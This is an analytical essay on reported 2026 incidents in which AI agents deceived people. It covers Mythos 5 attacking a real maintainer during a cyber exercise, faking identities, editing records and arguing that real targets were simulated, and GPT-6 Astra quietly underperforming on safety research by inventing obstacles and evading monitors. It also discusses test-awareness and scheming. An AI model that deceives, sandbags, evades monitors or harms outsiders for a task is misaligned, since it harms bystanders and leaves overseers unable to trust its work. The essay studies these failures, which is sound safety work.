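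The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that the margin between success and failure was narrow in several cases and that human vigilance had made the difference. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and ended every run within an hour. The correction delay was therefore little more than three days at most, whereas the public dates alone would allow up to five weeks.

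The institute contributed to this by deliberately giving the agents internet access and switching off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted limits. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

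Creating the fake identities was a way of deceiving outsiders. Editing the record was closer to hiding a step, but it was aimed at people reviewing the project, not the institute. UK AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. Anthropic reported no such concealment in its four incidents.

One part of the incident did extend beyond a single run. An agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these. Nothing in the institute's account suggests that any of the agents had a goal beyond solving the challenge.

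### Warnings changed the model's answers but not its actions

It was unclear at first whether Mythos 5 had understood that the maintainer was real, so UK AISI replayed the incident to find out. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces the results, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

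The researchers cut the original transcript just before the model submitted its malicious code and replaced it with a summary of the work so far. Agents on long tasks routinely continue from such summaries. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the internet was real and that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the situation.

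With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to describe an attack as harmful and out of scope more than half the time. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 therefore responded much more to a prohibition than to evidence that its actions would hurt someone. Anthropic had seen something similar when a reminder about scope stopped the model but signs that its target was real mostly did not. Both results fit a goal like "solve the exercise by any means nobody has forbidden", although even an explicit prohibition didn't always stop the model.

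The replays also give reason to doubt that people can discover an open agent's goal by asking about it. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether an attack would hurt a real person, it usually answered correctly, but its answer didn't predict what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they would need details of the training to check this.

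Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where their own answers indicated that doing so would harm a real person. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued the attack. But the result depends partly on which question the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

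When Mythos 5 claimed that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were often poor. It treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as proof that the exercise's designers had invented the person, though many real programmers use such tools. Some answers cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was fake. The researchers found 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the target was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

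Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task. Such reasoning can have the same effect on an overseer as hiding a step, even though it isn't quite lying, because the record describes a harmful action as harmless. As in Soares's story, a rule against harming people stopped applying once the model described the people differently. Unlike the AI in that story, though, Mythos 5 planned its deception in plain words.

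Anthropic's separate study of the incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), covers all nine runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The original attack was therefore not unusual for this model, but most of the others would probably have acted differently.

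According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic also said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. That is plausible for something as conspicuous as creating fake accounts, but in an earlier incident one of the company's monitors missed nearly all of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

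### How common the behaviour is

To find out whether the attack was a one-off, the institute built 100 simulated challenges in which an agent could attack someone outside the exercise. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to such a person or organisation, and the main reason that appeared in its reasoning when it did not try.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
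|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 got the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be too difficult, so a more capable model with the same attitude might go ahead. A low rate of bad behaviour in a weaker model can therefore be a poor predictor of how its successors will behave.

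The improvement in the newer Claude models is also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, while the newer models suspected this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the newer models have better goals or behave well when they recognise this kind of test. A model that behaves better when it suspects an alignment test isn't necessarily scheming, but its test results are less informative for much the same reason as a schemer's.

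GPT-6 Astra's 32% is uncertain for the opposite reason. In 89% of runs, its reasoning included a statement that the results it was receiving were fabricated. This was correct, so the model might have behaved better in a real exercise. But similar claims by Mythos 5 about real people were wrong.

### A model that quietly did less

OpenAI discovered another kind of concealment when its researchers had trouble getting GPT-6 Astra to help with safety work. One project, on detecting sabotage by AI models, was stuck for days with Astra but moved quickly once the researchers switched to another model. According to a report by the company's alignment team, which Zvi quotes, on safety tasks Astra added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself.

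OpenAI gave Astra matched sets of coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. It then scored the work against a hidden list of requirements. Astra met about 16% of the requirements on the capabilities tasks and about 10% on the safety tasks. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about equally well on both.

Most of the gap remained when OpenAI excluded the runs in which Astra refused openly or wrote in its reasoning that it would withhold help. It shrank substantially only when the company excluded every run with even a brief ethical doubt. Instructions to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of the original cases as misalignment.

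Astra also covertly withheld help in employees' everyday work. It explicitly decided in its reasoning to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. These figures are probably too low, since the experiment showed that Astra can underperform without writing down that decision. Astra expressed ethical doubt in 7.9% of safety tasks and 2.9% of capabilities tasks.

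Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He said a simpler explanation is that Astra finds these tasks questionable but doesn't want to refuse outright. Safety research often involves finding ways to make a model misbehave, which looks a lot like the misuse that companies train models to reject. Several other researchers also preferred this explanation. Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. Soares was more alarmed, and took the surprise as a sign that developers don't know what is going on inside their models.

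If Williams is right, this looks like goal misgeneralization. OpenAI presumably wanted Astra to avoid helping people do harm, but Astra learned to avoid work that resembles harm, including work meant to prevent it. The strong link with ethical doubt supports this reading, although OpenAI hasn't shown which part of the training caused it.

The finding counts against one of Carlsmith's reasons for worrying less about non-schemers, that they would be unlikely to perform below their ability or sabotage safety research. Astra seems to have done a mild version of both without planning a takeover. Weaker safety research is harmful whatever the motive, especially if a company relies on its current model to check the next one.

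An open refusal would have been much easier to deal with, because developers see a refusal immediately, whereas Astra's colleagues at OpenAI had to notice that its work was worse than it should have been. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four earlier models would sabotage safety research inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part in the research.

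### Does any of this show a long-term plan?

None of these cases shows an agent hiding its goal to gain power later. Mythos 5 was trying to solve a challenge, and Astra seems to have been trying to avoid certain work. Investigators found no sign of a longer-term plan in either case.

These agents' behavior is also evidence against scheming. A schemer that hoped to take over one day would have little reason to risk discovery for a cybersecurity exercise, yet Mythos 5 attacked a public project whose users could see what it was doing. A schemer trying to undermine safety research would also do better not to annoy researchers so much that they switched models. Carlsmith thinks a schemer might avoid even small acts of sabotage until it was extremely confident of escaping notice, because people could learn so much from catching it.

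In each case, people found the evidence. A maintainer distrusted the code, security staff noticed strange network traffic, and OpenAI's researchers compared Astra with another model. Deception that serves a task tends to leave traces because the agent has to act on the world to finish the task. The agent also has no reason to keep hiding what it did once the task is over.

But people can only count the deceptions they discover. As a made-up example, suppose agents deceive people 100 times, 80 times clumsily and 20 times carefully. If people discover 60 of the clumsy cases and one of the careful ones, about 98% of the known cases will be clumsy, compared with 80% of all cases. A record full of clumsy, task-related deception is therefore weak evidence that agents aren't also deceiving people more carefully.

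A model can behave better than another overall and still be harder to check. According to Transformer, OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for Astra that it would probably be unable to catch the model covertly trying to underperform. OpenAI also found that Astra could evade monitors that read its reasoning, though mostly when researchers told it to. Across OpenAI's alignment evaluations, however, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

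Anthropic argued that if Claude Mythos Preview had been consistently misaligned, Anthropic's tests would probably have revealed this. A writer at Redwood Research agrees that the model is probably not misaligned in this way, but largely because such misalignment seemed unlikely to begin with. The writer considers the experimental evidence that the model couldn't evade monitoring fairly weak, and thinks the same argument might fail for a later model.

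These agents probably deceived people for the sake of their tasks and were not scheming. That conclusion is fairly secure for Mythos 5, because it acted so recklessly, and somewhat less so for Astra, because its reasoning often didn't show why it did less.

### If open wrong goals become rare

More capable agents might show their wrong goals less often, but the evidence is mixed. In the institute's 100 simulated challenges, the rate of attempted attacks rose with each newer OpenAI model, from 0% to 7% to 32%. Among Claude models, it rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and then fell almost to zero. The effect of greater capability seems to depend on how developers train the agents.

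If it becomes rare for agents to pursue wrong goals openly, developers may have learned to give them better goals, or the agents may have learned when to hide wrong ones. Test results would improve equally in both cases. Developers would need other evidence to tell which had happened, such as tests that models don't recognise as tests or a reliable way to read what is going on inside the models.

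Some of the quieter agents might be schemers, and any catastrophe they caused would come from scheming. Others might be more like Mythos 5 or Astra, hiding a step whenever that helps with the task but having no larger plan. If one of these agents caused a catastrophe, scheming would not be the cause, but people would have lost much of the protection that openness gives them.

People would take longer to notice hidden errors, which would lengthen the delay before retraining (k in Buhl and colleagues' formula). They may also retrain the agent on false records and reward some of its errors, which would raise the share of mistakes that remain after training (ε′ in the formula).

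If an agent acts openly and its options widen gradually, people can hope that it will make a survivable error, and so warn them, before it does anything irreversible. Concealment would also weaken this hope, because an agent that has learned to cover up small violations may make its first survivable error without anyone noticing. Having a task and some experience of being stopped by people is enough to lead an agent to do this, even if it has no ambition.
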